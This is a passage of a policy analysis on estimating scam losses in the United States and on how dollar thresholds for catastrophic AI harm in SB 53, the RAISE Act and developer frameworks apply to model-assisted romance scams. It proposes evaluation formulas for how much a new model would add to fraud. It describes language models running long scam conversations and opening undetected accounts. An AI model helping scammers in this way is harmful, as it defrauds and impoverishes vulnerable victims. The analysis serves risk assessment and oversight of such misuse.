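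The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows how often people with very large losses report them. FTC (2025) gave the same reason for a similar range for 2024, from $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion. Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026) notes that only 6 per cent of older victims reported losing $100,000 or more, but their losses made up 70 per cent of the total.

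Estimates of older people's total losses depend heavily on how often victims report large losses, as a rough calculation shows. Only about 46 per cent of fraud reports include the victim's age. If the other reports are similar, older people reported losing about $6.5 billion, of which $4.6 billion came from losses of at least $100,000 and $2 billion from smaller ones. If victims report only 5 per cent of the smaller losses, those losses really amount to about $39 billion. Adding the large losses brings the total to $44 billion if victims report all of them. If they report only 5 per cent of the large losses too, the total is $130 billion, a little above the FTC's upper figure.

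The FBI's data make both ends of the FTC's range look doubtful. People aged 60 and over reported $7.7 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, which is 58 per cent of the FTC's lower estimate. Some of those losses came from crimes other than fraud, but so few victims complain to anyone that it seems unlikely a single agency received reports of about half the money lost. At the upper end, a reporting rate of 5 per cent for large losses would mean that nearly 300,000 older Americans each lost $100,000 or more in one year, whereas 12,444 reported such losses to the FBI. Many victims keep quiet out of shame, but someone who has lost that much has a strong reason to ask for help, particularly as the FBI can sometimes have a bank freeze the money.

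The FTC has made the same adjustment for people of all ages, and told Congress that fraud losses in 2024 could have been "as high as" $195.9 billion. *A Pervasive Threat* (Bera, 2025), a report for the Aspen Institute, a US think tank, omits that qualification and presents $196 billion as the FTC's estimate of annual losses.

Other organisations adjust for unreported losses more crudely. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) starts from the losses reported to the FBI for 2025 and seems to multiply every category by about 7.1. This assumes that victims report 14 per cent of their losses whatever the crime, although people who lose $50 in an online shop surely report at a different rate from people who lose a house. The federation also describes $6.3 billion in AI-enabled fraud as additional to the $148.2 billion. But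 the FBI attaches its AI label to complaints that it already counts under another type of crime, so most or all of the $6.3 billion should already be in the total.

### Surveys and the single large answer

Surveys can reach victims who never complained to anybody. Bera analysed survey answers from 3,812 American adults for the Aspen Institute, collected in December 2024 and January 2025 and weighted to represent the whole adult population. A third had experienced a fraud or scam, or an attempted one, in the previous year. Their answers imply at least $42.7 billion in unrefunded losses, with an average loss of nearly $2,400. The survey covered money taken without permission, such as through a stolen card number, as well as money taken through deception, such as in a romance scam.

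Herley, writing with Dinei Florêncio, explained in *Sex, Lies and Cybercrime Surveys* (2011) why such totals are fragile. A survey estimates the national loss as

N × (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

where n is the number of respondents, N is the population and each x is one respondent's loss. A single answer of x therefore adds N × x / n to the total. In a sample of 1,000 scaled to 200 million people, each respondent stands for 200,000. One person who falsely reports losing $50,000 adds $10 billion, and a false report of $7,500 adds $1.5 billion.

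Errors in surveys of scam losses don't cancel out. A respondent may invent a loss, misremember its size or type an extra zero, but nobody can report a negative loss to balance it. Most respondents have lost nothing, so even a very low rate of false answers among them can outweigh the true answers from the few real victims.

The Aspen survey is almost four times as large as the one in this example, but each respondent still represents about 70,000 adults. One false report of a $50,000 loss would add $3.5 billion, or 8 per cent of the total.

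Deleting survey answers that look too large can also remove real losses to long-form scams. These losses are rare enough that a survey may miss them altogether. In 2025 the FBI received 61,559 complaints about cryptocurrency investment fraud, with an average loss of about $117,000. If the true number of victims were twice that, a sample of 3,812 adults would contain fewer than two of them on average, and about one such sample in six would contain none. Each victim in the sample would add about $8 billion to the estimated national total. A survey of this size can measure common small losses fairly well, but its total for romance baiting would depend mostly on chance.

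The Global Anti-Scam Alliance, whose members include companies and consumer groups, surveyed about 46,000 adults in 42 countries and territories and estimated that scams cost the world $442 billion in 2025. A year earlier, it had put global losses at just over $1 trillion. Complaints in the United States rose over the same period, and it is very unlikely that losses everywhere else fell by more than half. The drop more likely came from a change in method or in a small number of very large answers. The $442 billion may be the right order of magnitude, but comparing it with the previous year's figure doesn't show whether scams are growing.

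### Following the cryptocurrency

Blockchain tracing depends much less on what victims remember or admit. Griffin and Mei started with cryptocurrency addresses reported by romance-baiting victims, then followed the money through the public ledger to the exchanges where criminals could cash it out. They found that at least $75 billion reached suspicious exchange accounts between January 2020 and February 2024. About $15 billion of it came from exchanges that American investors commonly use. The total varies between drafts of their paper. Elsewhere they give a rate of $27.8 billion a year, which would come to $83 billion in only three years.

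A ledger records amounts and addresses but not the reason for a payment. Launderers may move the proceeds of illegal gambling, drug sales and hacking through the same accounts, so some of the $75 billion probably never belonged to a scam victim. Some of it may also have been the scammers' own money, such as the small "profits" they pay to victims.

Blockchain tracing also misses victims who didn't pay in cryptocurrency. In the FBI's data for 2025, only $395 million of the $929 million lost to romance and similar confidence scams involved cryptocurrency. The rest would appear on a blockchain only if launderers later converted it. Investigators can follow only the addresses they know about, which helps explain why TRM Labs and Chainalysis arrived at such different totals for 2025.

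### Why the totals are so far apart

The methods differ in whose losses they count, over what period and for which crimes, before any error comes in.

| Method | Figure | Whose losses | Which crimes | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints to the FBI | $20.9 billion in 2025 | People and businesses, mostly American | All internet crime | Most victims don't complain |
| Complaints to the FTC | $15.9 billion in 2025 | American consumers | Fraud, online or offline | Most victims don't complain |
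| Complaints adjusted by the FTC | $13.3 billion to $119.5 billion in 2025 | Americans aged 60 and over | Fraud, online or offline | Unknown reporting rate for large losses |
| Aspen Institute survey | At least $42.7 billion in about a year to January 2025 | American adults | Scams and unauthorised payments, after refunds | Very few large losses in the sample |
| Global Anti-Scam Alliance survey | $442 billion in 2025 | Adults worldwide | Scams | A few answers can dominate |
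| Griffin and Mei's tracing | At least $75 billion from 2020 to early 2024 | Cryptocurrency users worldwide | Romance baiting and anything laundered with it | Money from other sources |

Estimates of total losses differ widely even when they cover roughly the same people and year. American consumers reported $12.8 billion in losses to the FTC for 2024. The Aspen survey implies that this was about 30 per cent of the money lost, while the FTC's upper estimate implies 6.5 per cent. The finding that 4.8 per cent of victims complain could be consistent with either estimate, because it measures the share of victims who complain rather than the share of money they lost. If people with large losses complain far more often than people who lost $50, that 4.8 per cent could easily account for 30 per cent of the losses. The survey may also have missed most of the people with large losses, which would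 make its total too low.

Both explanations are probably partly right. This evidence fits annual US losses of several tens of billions of dollars better than $16 billion or $196 billion, but it doesn't rule out $100 billion.

Better coordination among US agencies would remove some of the confusion. The US Government Accountability Office testified in *Consumer Protection* (2026) that at least 13 federal agencies work to counter scams, each largely on its own. Bera recommends that the agencies adopt common definitions and that national surveys ask about scams and unauthorised payments separately.

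### What could count as damage

All of these figures concern money that victims paid out, which is only one meaning of economic damage. The simplest measure is gross payments, or everything the victim sent. A net measure subtracts whatever came back, but a refund from a bank's own funds shifts that part of the loss to the bank. Suppose a woman sends $100,000 to a fake investment platform, which lets her withdraw $5,000 as a "profit". The police later recover $10,000 for her, and her bank refunds $20,000 from its own funds. Her gross payments are $100,000 and her net loss is $65,000. Including the bank's $20,000, their combined loss is $85,000.

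Meta's wording covers losses to individuals and organisations, so $85,000 is the right figure. None of the published totals measures exactly this. The Aspen survey leaves out refunded money even when a bank bore the loss, and tracing mostly measures gross flows. Complaints record what victims say they lost, sometimes before any money is recovered.

A broader definition would add spending on prevention and policing, such as the cost of bank staff who check unusual transfers, moderators who remove fake profiles, investigators, and courts. Most of this spending guards against several crimes at once, so any share assigned to scams is partly arbitrary. Including it also complicates comparisons over time. If banks spend an extra $1 billion and prevent $3 billion in theft, total damage falls by $2 billion even though prevention spending has risen.

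Scams also harm victims' health, but that harm is hard to express in dollars. Bera cites a survey by the Identity Theft Resource Center, an American charity, in which a quarter of identity crime victims had thought about suicide. That rate may not apply to scam victims. When US regulators weigh the cost of a safety rule, they typically value preventing one death at $10 million or more. At $10 million each, 100 suicides would add $1 billion to the damage, about as much as Americans reported losing to romance and confidence scams in 2025.

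Lost trust is even harder to measure. Christopher Mufarrige, who heads consumer protection at the FTC, argues that fraud prevents markets from "operating efficiently". People may ignore genuine calls from their bank, give up on dating apps or avoid a sound investment because it resembles a fake one. Honest businesses then lose customers who were never scammed. This harm could be large, but none of the totals above includes it. To measure it, researchers would have to estimate what people would have done if there were less fraud.

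### Stolen money as a transfer

Economists often treat stolen money partly as a transfer, because fraud moves wealth instead of destroying it. If everyone's wealth counts equally, including the criminal's, the cost to society is only the resources people use to commit the crime, prevent it and deal with its consequences.

A simple formula shows how much this choice matters:

D = N − w × (N − K) + E

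D is the total damage. N is the money that criminals take from victims and their banks, minus anything they return or the police recover. K is what the criminals spend to get it, so N − K is their profit. E covers all other costs, including prevention, policing, harm to health and lost trust. The weight w runs from 0, if the criminals' profit is not counted, to 1, if it counts as much as anyone else's money. If N is $20 billion, K is $6 billion and E is $10 billion, the damage is $30 billion when w is 0 and $16 billion when w is 1.

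There are good reasons to keep w close to 0. Few people think that a thief's enjoyment of the money makes up for the victim's loss, and $50,000 usually matters more to a pensioner than to the owner of a scam compound. The case is simpler for a national total, because money taken by scammers abroad leaves the country. There is no reason to count the gains of a gang in Myanmar in an American total.

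Even if w is 1, the total can still be large. Gangs that compete for the same victims will keep spending on accounts, persuaders and bribes as long as an extra dollar brings in more than a dollar. Competition can therefore push K towards N, so that the gangs spend nearly as much on the scams as they steal.

Under the pure transfer view, automation can reduce measured damage even when scammers steal more. Suppose that language models raise N from $20 billion to $30 billion and cut K from $6 billion to $2 billion, while E stays the same. With w at 0, damage rises from $30 billion to $40 billion. With w at 1, it falls from $16 billion to $12 billion, because the scammers waste fewer resources. The pure transfer view is therefore a poor guide to whether a model is dangerous, since it treats this change as an improvement despite a 50 per cent increase in theft. Any reduction in forced labour is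 a real benefit, but it belongs in E, because the low wages in K greatly understate what the workers suffer.

### Finding long-form scams and AI in the data

Neither the FBI nor the FTC publishes a total for long-form scams. The closest figure is the FBI's for cryptocurrency investment fraud, $7.2 billion in 2025, which was more than for any other kind of fraud. The FBI describes this fraud as long-term scams run largely by criminal groups in Southeast Asia. But its count of these complaints, 61,559, is the same as its count for all investment fraud linked to cryptocurrency, and it applies the cryptocurrency label to any complaint that mentions virtual currency. The figure therefore seems to include short scams too, such as when someone sees an advert for a fake exchange and sends money the same day.

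The $7.2 billion also leaves out some long-form scams. The FBI gives each complaint only one crime type, so a romance baiting case may be counted as either investment fraud or confidence and romance fraud. Losses in the second category were $929 million, but they include calls from a supposed grandchild in trouble, which may last only minutes. Adding the two figures gives about $8.2 billion, which is a reasonable guide to the scale of reported losses but not a strict upper limit, because some fake jobs and other frauds also run for weeks. The FTC's $7.9 billion for investment scams has the same weakness, since the category is based on what the scammer offered and not on how long the scam lasted.

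Banks may be better placed to identify these scams. In the Aspen survey, about 77 per cent of people who had money taken told their bank or the company involved, while only 8 per cent told the police. A bank can see how many payments a customer made, and can tell a scam from card theft by whether the customer authorised them. It rarely sees the messages that led to the payments, so it would have to ask the customer how the contact began.

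The use of AI is even harder to detect. The FBI began labelling complaints as AI-related in its 2025 data, and linked $893 million in losses to the 22,364 complaints with that label. But the label means only that the complaint mentions AI. A victim who put money into a fake "AI trading" product would count, even if people wrote every message. Such complaints are probably common, since the FTC has sued several companies for falsely claiming that their AI products would make customers money. The count would leave out someone who wrote to a chatbot for months without suspecting that it was one.

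The second error is probably much larger for romance scams. Only $19 million of romance scam losses, or 2 per cent, were labelled as involving AI, compared with 7 per cent of investment fraud losses. A language model can take over the conversation more easily than any other part of a romance scam, so the share is probably low because many victims didn't notice that scammers were using AI.

The FBI counts 22,364 complaints that mention AI, but its breakdown of them by type of crime adds up to only about 13,500. It also gives two different figures, $659 million and $742 million, for losses in complaints that mention both AI and cryptocurrency. If the AI total rises next year, the reason may be that scammers used more AI or that more of their victims thought to mention it.

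## How a dollar threshold could be set

Lawmakers and AI developers have already set dollar thresholds for catastrophic harm from a model, ranging from $500 million to hundreds of billions of dollars. Meta has not set one for Cyber 3, and if it did, the number might matter less than the rules for what to count. Losses from the same wave of scams can total $75 million or $5 billion, depending on whether the rules count one gang or all of them, and one model or every model on the market.

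### The sums in existing rules

California's definition has become the usual one in American state law. *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) defines a risk as catastrophic if a frontier model could foreseeably play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in destroying or taking property worth over $1 billion, in "a single incident". The model must also give expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, escape human control, or commit a cyberattack or certain crimes with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Those crimes include theft by false pretence, so a scam can qualify in principle.

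An earlier draft of the bill was broader. It also counted damage from a single "scheme, or course of conduct" and required only that human intervention be "limited", according to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July 2025 hearing.

New York also began with a broader rule. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, set the threshold at $1 billion and did not require the total to come from a single incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*. The amending bill, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January, defines catastrophic risk almost word for word as SB 53 does. The engrossed bill for the Illinois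 General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does the same. That act became law in July 2026, and WSGR Data Advisor (2026) describes it as largely modelled on the California and New York laws.

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, set a lower threshold. An early version analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee put it at $500 million in harm from a model that acted on its own in ways that would be crimes if a person did them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets by far the highest threshold, at hundreds of billions of dollars.

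| Rule | Sum | Losses that count together | Human involvement | Could many small thefts reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, early 2024 version (vetoed) | $500 million | All damage by a model | None: the model acts autonomously | Yes, if software runs the scams |
| RAISE Act, 2025 version (replaced) | $1 billion | All damage that a developer's model causes or materially enables | No meaningful intervention | Yes, if software runs the scams |
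| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Over $1 billion | One incident, scheme or course of conduct | Limited intervention | Yes, if one operation commits them |
| SB 53 as enacted, amended RAISE Act, Illinois bill | Over $1 billion | One incident | No meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision | Probably not |
| OpenAI | Hundreds of billions | No limit stated | No limit stated | Only on a scale close to today's worldwide losses |
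| Meta, Cyber 3 | None | Losses from scaled fraud | Some steps automated | Yes, but nobody can say when |

For OpenAI, even a threshold of $200 billion would be nearly half of the $442 billion in scam losses that the Global Anti-Scam Alliance estimated worldwide for 2025, and a single model could hardly add that much.

A legislature can reasonably set a lower dollar threshold for requiring a report than for imposing a ban, but California's bills did the opposite. SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and its threshold was $500 million. SB 53 mostly requires developers to assess such risks, publish their methods and report incidents, and its threshold is $1 billion. The findings at the start of SB 53 don't explain that choice. California's Department of Technology recommends changes to key definitions each year, but its review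 covers only which models and developers fall under the law, so it doesn't include the threshold. Starting in 2028, the office that administers New York's RAISE Act may recommend changes to any part of that law.

### What "single incident" leaves out

California's legislature dropped the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct" from SB 53 between July and September 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said in its September analysis, *SB 53* (2025), that amendments had narrowed the bill to address opposition, partly by "narrowing and refining various definitions", but it gave no specific reason for deleting this phrase.

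The statute doesn't define "incident". If it means one victim's loss, romance baiting would almost never qualify, because hardly anyone has $1 billion to lose. If it means everything scammers do with a model after its release, the word "single" adds nothing. The most plausible reading that would include scams counts one operation's campaign as one incident, particularly if the same software runs every conversation from the same instructions. But such a campaign is clearly a "scheme", and the legislature took that word out. A court might decide that the deleted words were redundant, though a developer's lawyers would surely argue that the deletion was deliberate.

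Few known operations would reach $1 billion even on that reading. The scheme whose proceeds Jingliang Su laundered would have had to be 27 times as large to reach it. At an average loss of $50,000, an operation would need 20,000 victims. The $14 billion in bitcoin that US authorities seized in the case against Chen Zhi suggests the largest criminal groups could reach that amount, although some of the $14 billion may have come from other crimes or from a rise in the price of bitcoin.

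The condition about human oversight excludes more, because people usually handle the stage at which victims pay. One experienced persuader who takes over for the last few messages could put a billion-dollar operation outside the definition, even if software had courted the victims for months and the victims lost just as much. The July draft's "limited human intervention" would have fit such an operation much better. The enacted wording makes more sense for an agent that commits crimes by itself while nobody is watching.

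A manager who starts the software and checks the takings once a week is a harder case. A prosecutor and a developer would probably disagree about whether that is "meaningful" supervision.

These state laws also apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The altered Llama model that scored highest in the UK tests is far too small to qualify. Scammers who prefer small models they can run themselves may cause large losses without using a model that legally counts as a frontier model.

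Suicides among victims could in theory exceed the 50-person threshold long before losses reached $1 billion. But the single-incident requirement seems to apply to deaths as well, so the same problem arises.

### One set of losses, six answers

The size of the loss counted towards a threshold depends heavily on the counting rules, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose victims lose $40 billion a year to scams, including $10 billion to the types of scam that new models affect. Losses in those types then rise by 50 per cent, which adds $5 billion. Suppose also that 10 per cent of the increase is due to one particular model, meaning that scammers could not have achieved it with the available alternatives. That model has added $0.5 billion, or $1.5 billion if its share is 30 per cent. If the largest campaign accounts for 5 per cent of the $1.5 billion, it has added $75 million.

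| What the rule counts | Amount | Over $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| All scam losses before the rise | $40 billion | Yes |
| All losses in the affected types after the rise | $15 billion | Yes |
| Losses added by all models | $5 billion | Yes |
| Losses added by this model, at 30% | $1.5 billion | Yes |
| Losses added by this model, at 10% | $0.5 billion | No |
| Losses added by this model through its largest campaign, at 30% | $75 million | No |

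A threshold for total scam losses cannot be used to judge a model, because losses had passed it before the model existed. If the threshold counts only the losses that one model adds, whether the model reaches it depends on the model's share of the increase. With a $1 billion threshold and a $5 billion increase, that share would have to be at least 20 per cent.

If the rule counts only one campaign, the model's share of the increase no longer matters. Even if the model had caused the entire $5 billion increase, a campaign responsible for 5 per cent of it would have added only $250 million. Lawmakers who want to cover waves of scams therefore have to decide, before addressing attribution, whether the losses must come from a single incident.

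SB 53 combines these choices in an unusual way, by counting all the damage from an incident toward its $1 billion threshold while requiring only that the model materially contribute to it. A campaign that took 5 per cent of all the money stolen through the affected types of scam, including what it would have stolen without the model, would take $750 million. It would need about 6.7 per cent to reach $1 billion. That is still a very large operation, but the threshold is much easier to reach than if only the damage added by the model counted.

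The period over which losses are counted also matters. At a share of 10 per cent, the model adds $0.5 billion a year, so its total passes $1 billion just after two years. At 30 per cent, it adds $375 million in a quarter, so it would stay under $1 billion in a quarterly test. A year is a sensible compromise because it is long enough for a romance scam to run its course, and agencies already publish yearly figures. Over a longer period, it becomes hard to justify blaming one model because competitors will have released equally good ones.

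Whether losses meet the threshold can also depend on which countries are counted. If Americans bear 60 per cent of the losses, the $1.5 billion worldwide becomes $0.9 billion in the United States. The text of SB 53 does not limit the damage to California, and a developer setting its own threshold has even less reason to count losses in only one place. For example, a model used for scams in Swahili may do most of its harm to people whose losses are not included in US totals.

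For a release decision, the most useful amount is the total loss one model would add worldwide in a year, across all campaigns, compared with the alternatives scammers already have. The Frontier Model Forum lists a similar question as open for cyberattacks, where developers have not settled whether to measure the cumulative help a model gives to many novices or the help it gives to one attacker planning something large. The harm from scams is almost entirely cumulative, so a threshold applied to each theft separately would miss the combined losses from a hundred thousand ordinary ones.

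At $50,000 per victim, a $1 billion loss would mean 20,000 victims, which is terrible but well short of the hundreds of thousands of ruined households that would fit Meta's idea of a catastrophe. Two hundred thousand such households would lose $10 billion. A developer could use both sums, adding safeguards when a model might add $1 billion a year to scam losses and refusing to publish its weights when it might add $10 billion. Either sum would undercount harm to the poor. If low-cost automated conversation led scammers to take $400 each from two million people, the total would be only $800 million, although many of those people might be unable to pay their rent. A second limit, on the number of households that lose most of their savings, would account for some of this harm.

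### Dividing a loss among several models

The 10 and 30 per cent shares in the illustration are difficult to determine, because scammers can choose among models and often use several together. Suppose that models A and B are equally good at running scams, and that scammers take $10 billion a year without either model and $15 billion with one or both. If A's developer withdrew it, scammers would switch to B and losses would stay at $15 billion. A has therefore added nothing to losses, and by the same reasoning neither has B, although the two together have added $5 billion a year.

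Losses can be counted twice when models do different jobs. Suppose scam losses rise by $5 billion, and scammers need model A for conversation and model B for managing accounts. Withdrawing either model would prevent the whole increase, so the full $5 billion would be attributed to each, for a total of $10 billion.

The Shapley value, a standard method in game theory, divides such a result by averaging what each model adds over every order in which the models could have appeared. When A and B are substitutes, the first to arrive adds $5 billion and the other adds nothing. When scammers need both, only the later arrival adds anything. Each model averages $2.5 billion in both cases, so the shares now add up to the true increase of $5 billion.

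But a fair division is a poor guide to what a developer should do next. If B is already public and nobody can recall it, withholding A prevents no losses, whatever A's Shapley value is. Like Meta's baseline for rating a release, though, a test of only what A adds can miss a series of small increases. Developers would do better to apply two tests, one for what the new model adds to existing ones and one for what all general-purpose models have added since a fixed date. If the combined total passed, say, $10 billion a year, each developer would have to meet a stricter limit for its next model.

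Lawmakers have mostly avoided dividing the money. The test in the early version of SB 1047 was whether the harm would be significantly harder to cause "without access to a covered model". On a natural reading, A and B both fail this test, because the comparison is with a world that has neither. SB 53 excludes risks from information that people can easily find elsewhere, but only if the other source is not itself a foundation model, so a risk is not excluded just because a competitor's chatbot gives the same information. The 2025 version of the RAISE Act used a test similar to the one courts use in injury cases. When a person inflicted the harm, the developer's activities counted only if they were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of them, and reasonable measures could have prevented or reduced the harm.

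These tests are easier to apply than a percentage, and they suit a court reviewing one past event. They are less helpful to a developer who has to estimate whether a model will add $0.5 billion or $1.5 billion in losses over the next year.

### Why loss figures come too late

Nobody can measure the losses a model causes until it has been released, and the figures then take more than a year to appear. A scam that begins in April may run until the autumn, the victim may take months to accept what happened, and the FBI publishes each year's count the following year. Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 and several new versions by October. Any effect of the April release on American losses will first appear in figures published in 2027, mixed with the effects of later versions and rival models.

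Incident-reporting deadlines don't solve this. The deadline is 15 days under SB 53, and 72 hours under New York's amended law and the Illinois General Assembly's bill. But financial harm becomes reportable only when a catastrophic risk has materialised, which for scams means more than $1 billion in losses. A developer can see some of the messages and almost none of the payments, so it can't tell when the combined losses of thousands of separate victims pass that total.

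Small trial releases can provide earlier evidence. Meta plans to publish safety reports that include risks it observes during "controlled deployments", in which only a limited percentage of users get a new model. A trial of a few weeks could show whether scammers start using the model and for what. But it would end before most romance scams reached the first large payment, and careful criminals might wait for the full release.

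Developers can still use loss data to gauge the size of the market that a new model might enlarge and to check old predictions. But they have to base new predictions on things that evaluators can measure in advance.

### From a dollar sum to a test score

The simplest estimate starts with how many conversations scammers can hold at once:

yearly loss = M × (365 / t) × p × L

M is the number of simultaneous conversations and t is their average length in days. As before, p is the conversion rate and L is the average loss per victim. Suppose software holds 100,000 conversations at once, and they last eight days on average because most people soon stop replying. That makes about 4.6 million conversations a year. With a conversion rate of 0.04 per cent and an average loss of $50,000 per victim, the average loss per conversation is $20 and the yearly loss is about $91 million. Reaching $1 billion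 would take about 1.1 million simultaneous conversations, more than 40 times the number of people the dating-app studio is known to have reached in two weeks.

The weakness of this estimate is that nobody knows the conversion rate. If it were 0.8 per cent, as it might be for workers who choose their targets carefully, 55,000 simultaneous conversations would be enough. The rate also tends to fall as scammers contact less promising people, so an evaluator can't raise M and assume p stays the same.

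Comparing a new model with an existing one avoids much of this problem, since experiments measure relative success better than absolute success. The estimate then becomes:

added loss = B × s × f × (c × r − 1)

B is the amount scammers take each year from the affected types of scam using existing models. Of that money, s is the share taken by operations that would switch to the new model, and f is the fraction of those operations' takings that accounts and laundering don't already limit. With the new model, an operation can hold c times as many conversations as with the best alternative, and each conversation is r times as likely to end in payment.

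Suppose B is $10 billion, s is 50 per cent and f is 60 per cent. If the new model lets operations hold 1.2 times as many conversations and makes each 1.25 times as likely to succeed, c × r is 1.5 and the added loss is $1.5 billion. If only 25 per cent of the market would switch and only 40 per cent of that had room to grow, the same model would add $0.5 billion. These results match the two in the earlier illustration, but the shares of 30 and 10 per cent, which were unexplained there, now come from adoption and spare capacity, which investigators can study.

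A developer can also work backwards from the threshold. For an added loss of T, the model reaches it when

c × r = 1 + T / (B × s × f)

If T is $1 billion, the score is about 1.33 under the higher assumptions about adoption and capacity, and 2 under the lower ones. A cautious developer would choose 1.33 and publish it before testing. A model would then count as high-risk if it multiplied successful conversations by more than 1.33. Meta has this kind of number for simple hacking challenges but not for Cyber 3.

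Evaluators could measure r with volunteers, as Gressel and colleagues did, by comparing how many follow a harmless request after a week of conversation. They would need far more than the 22 volunteers in that study. If 46 per cent comply with the existing model, a test would need about 170 volunteers for each model to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-third increase in that rate. That would be expensive, but a large developer could easily afford it. Complying would still cost the volunteers nothing, so evaluators would have to assume that the ratio also holds for requests for money.

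To measure c, evaluators could run hundreds of long conversations with simulated targets and count how many one supervisor can handle before the model mixes up names, contradicts its story or needs help. Simulated targets are good enough for this test because it measures whether the software keeps working, not whether people believe it.

The model may also change f. If it can open accounts that platforms don't detect, operations that had run out of accounts can grow again. In the example, raising f from 60 to 90 per cent increases the added loss from $1.5 billion to $2.25 billion, even if the model is no better at conversation. A conversation test would miss this increase, so the same estimate needs to include the results of the account and payment tests.

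Cost per victim is another warning sign. It equals k / p, where k is the cost of one conversation and p is the conversion rate. At 20 cents per conversation and a conversion rate of 0.04 per cent, an operation spends $500 to find each victim. At $8 per conversation, near the top of the range for forced labour, it would spend $20,000. The operation can profit only from people who have more than this cost to lose. A new model that cuts the cost per victim from $500 to $100 might barely change the takings from wealthy victims, but it would make many people with a few hundred dollars worth pursuing. Evaluators should then include those people's likely losses in B, which otherwise reflects only the victims scammers pursue today.

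### Ranges and false precision

Analysts already model cyberattacks in ways that could support this kind of estimate. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to break an attack into steps, find the bottlenecks where AI would help most, state their assumptions and link each threat to specific tests. A quantitative risk model adds numbers for how many attackers try, how often they try, how likely they are to get through each step and how much damage a successful attack does. Experts usually give a range for each number, and a computer combines thousands of random draws from those ranges.

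Scams suit the method better than most catastrophes do, because scammers defraud people every day and banks could check a forecast within a year or two. Modellers of a devastating attack on a power grid have very few past cases to learn from.

The illustration looks less tidy once its inputs have ranges. Suppose that experts are 90 per cent confident in each of these:

| Input | Middle value | Range |
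|---|---|---|
| Yearly losses in the affected types (B) | $10 billion | $5 billion to $20 billion |
| Share that the model could affect (s × f) | 17% | 10% to 30% |
| Increase in that share (c × r − 1) | 50% | 25% to 100% |

If the inputs are independent and their uncertainty is symmetrical in ratios, so that half the median is as likely as double, the median estimate of the added loss is about $0.87 billion. The 90 per cent range is about $0.3 billion to $2.7 billion, and the loss has about a 42 per cent chance of exceeding $1 billion. The mean is about $1.1 billion, higher than the median because the high outcomes are further from it than the low ones.

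Whether this model falls below or above the threshold depends on whether the developer uses the middle estimate or the average, respectively. A rule therefore needs a probability as well as a dollar amount, such as "no more than a 10 per cent chance of adding $1 billion in a year". The model in the example easily fails that rule. SB 53 refers to a "foreseeable and material risk" but doesn't specify a probability.

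Even if better tests of the model narrowed the increase to between 42 and 60 per cent, the estimated added loss would still range from about $0.35 billion to $2.1 billion. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about how much scammers steal now and how many operations have room to grow. Banks, exchanges and platforms know more about both than an AI developer does.

Critics can object that this calculation gives false precision. When someone multiplies five guesses and gets $1.5 billion, people trust the result more than they should trust any of the guesses. An experienced fraud investigator might do better by looking at the whole case, including facts that can't be put into a formula. The Frontier Model Forum partly supports this objection. It finds risk thresholds hard to apply reliably and notes that developers most often rely on capability thresholds for cyberattacks instead.

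The objection is right that the decision to release a model shouldn't depend on whether a single estimate came to $0.98 billion or $1.02 billion. But expert judgement also relies on guesses. An investigator who concludes that a model would not "substantially contribute" to large-scale scams must have some view of how many gangs would use it and what else limits them. If investigators don't write these views down, two of them can agree on the conclusion while disagreeing about every reason for it, and nobody can check either of them against later losses. The Frontier Model Forum warns that undefined words such as "significant" may make it hard to compare standards between companies. Experts also supply most of the inputs to the formula, so dropping the estimate would mean relying on the same judgement with less of it written down.

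A dollar threshold can work alongside capability thresholds, and its best use is to justify one. The score of 1.33 is a capability threshold justified this way, so anyone who thinks it too strict can say which input they would change.

The more serious danger is that a developer picks the inputs to get the answer it wants. In the example, lowering the share that the model could affect from 30 to 10 per cent cuts the added loss from $1.5 billion to $0.5 billion without any change to the model. Publishing the inputs before testing, or letting someone else choose them, would make this harder. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire independent auditors each year to check compliance with the law, including whether a developer follows its own framework. A published score for fraud would give the auditors something definite to check.
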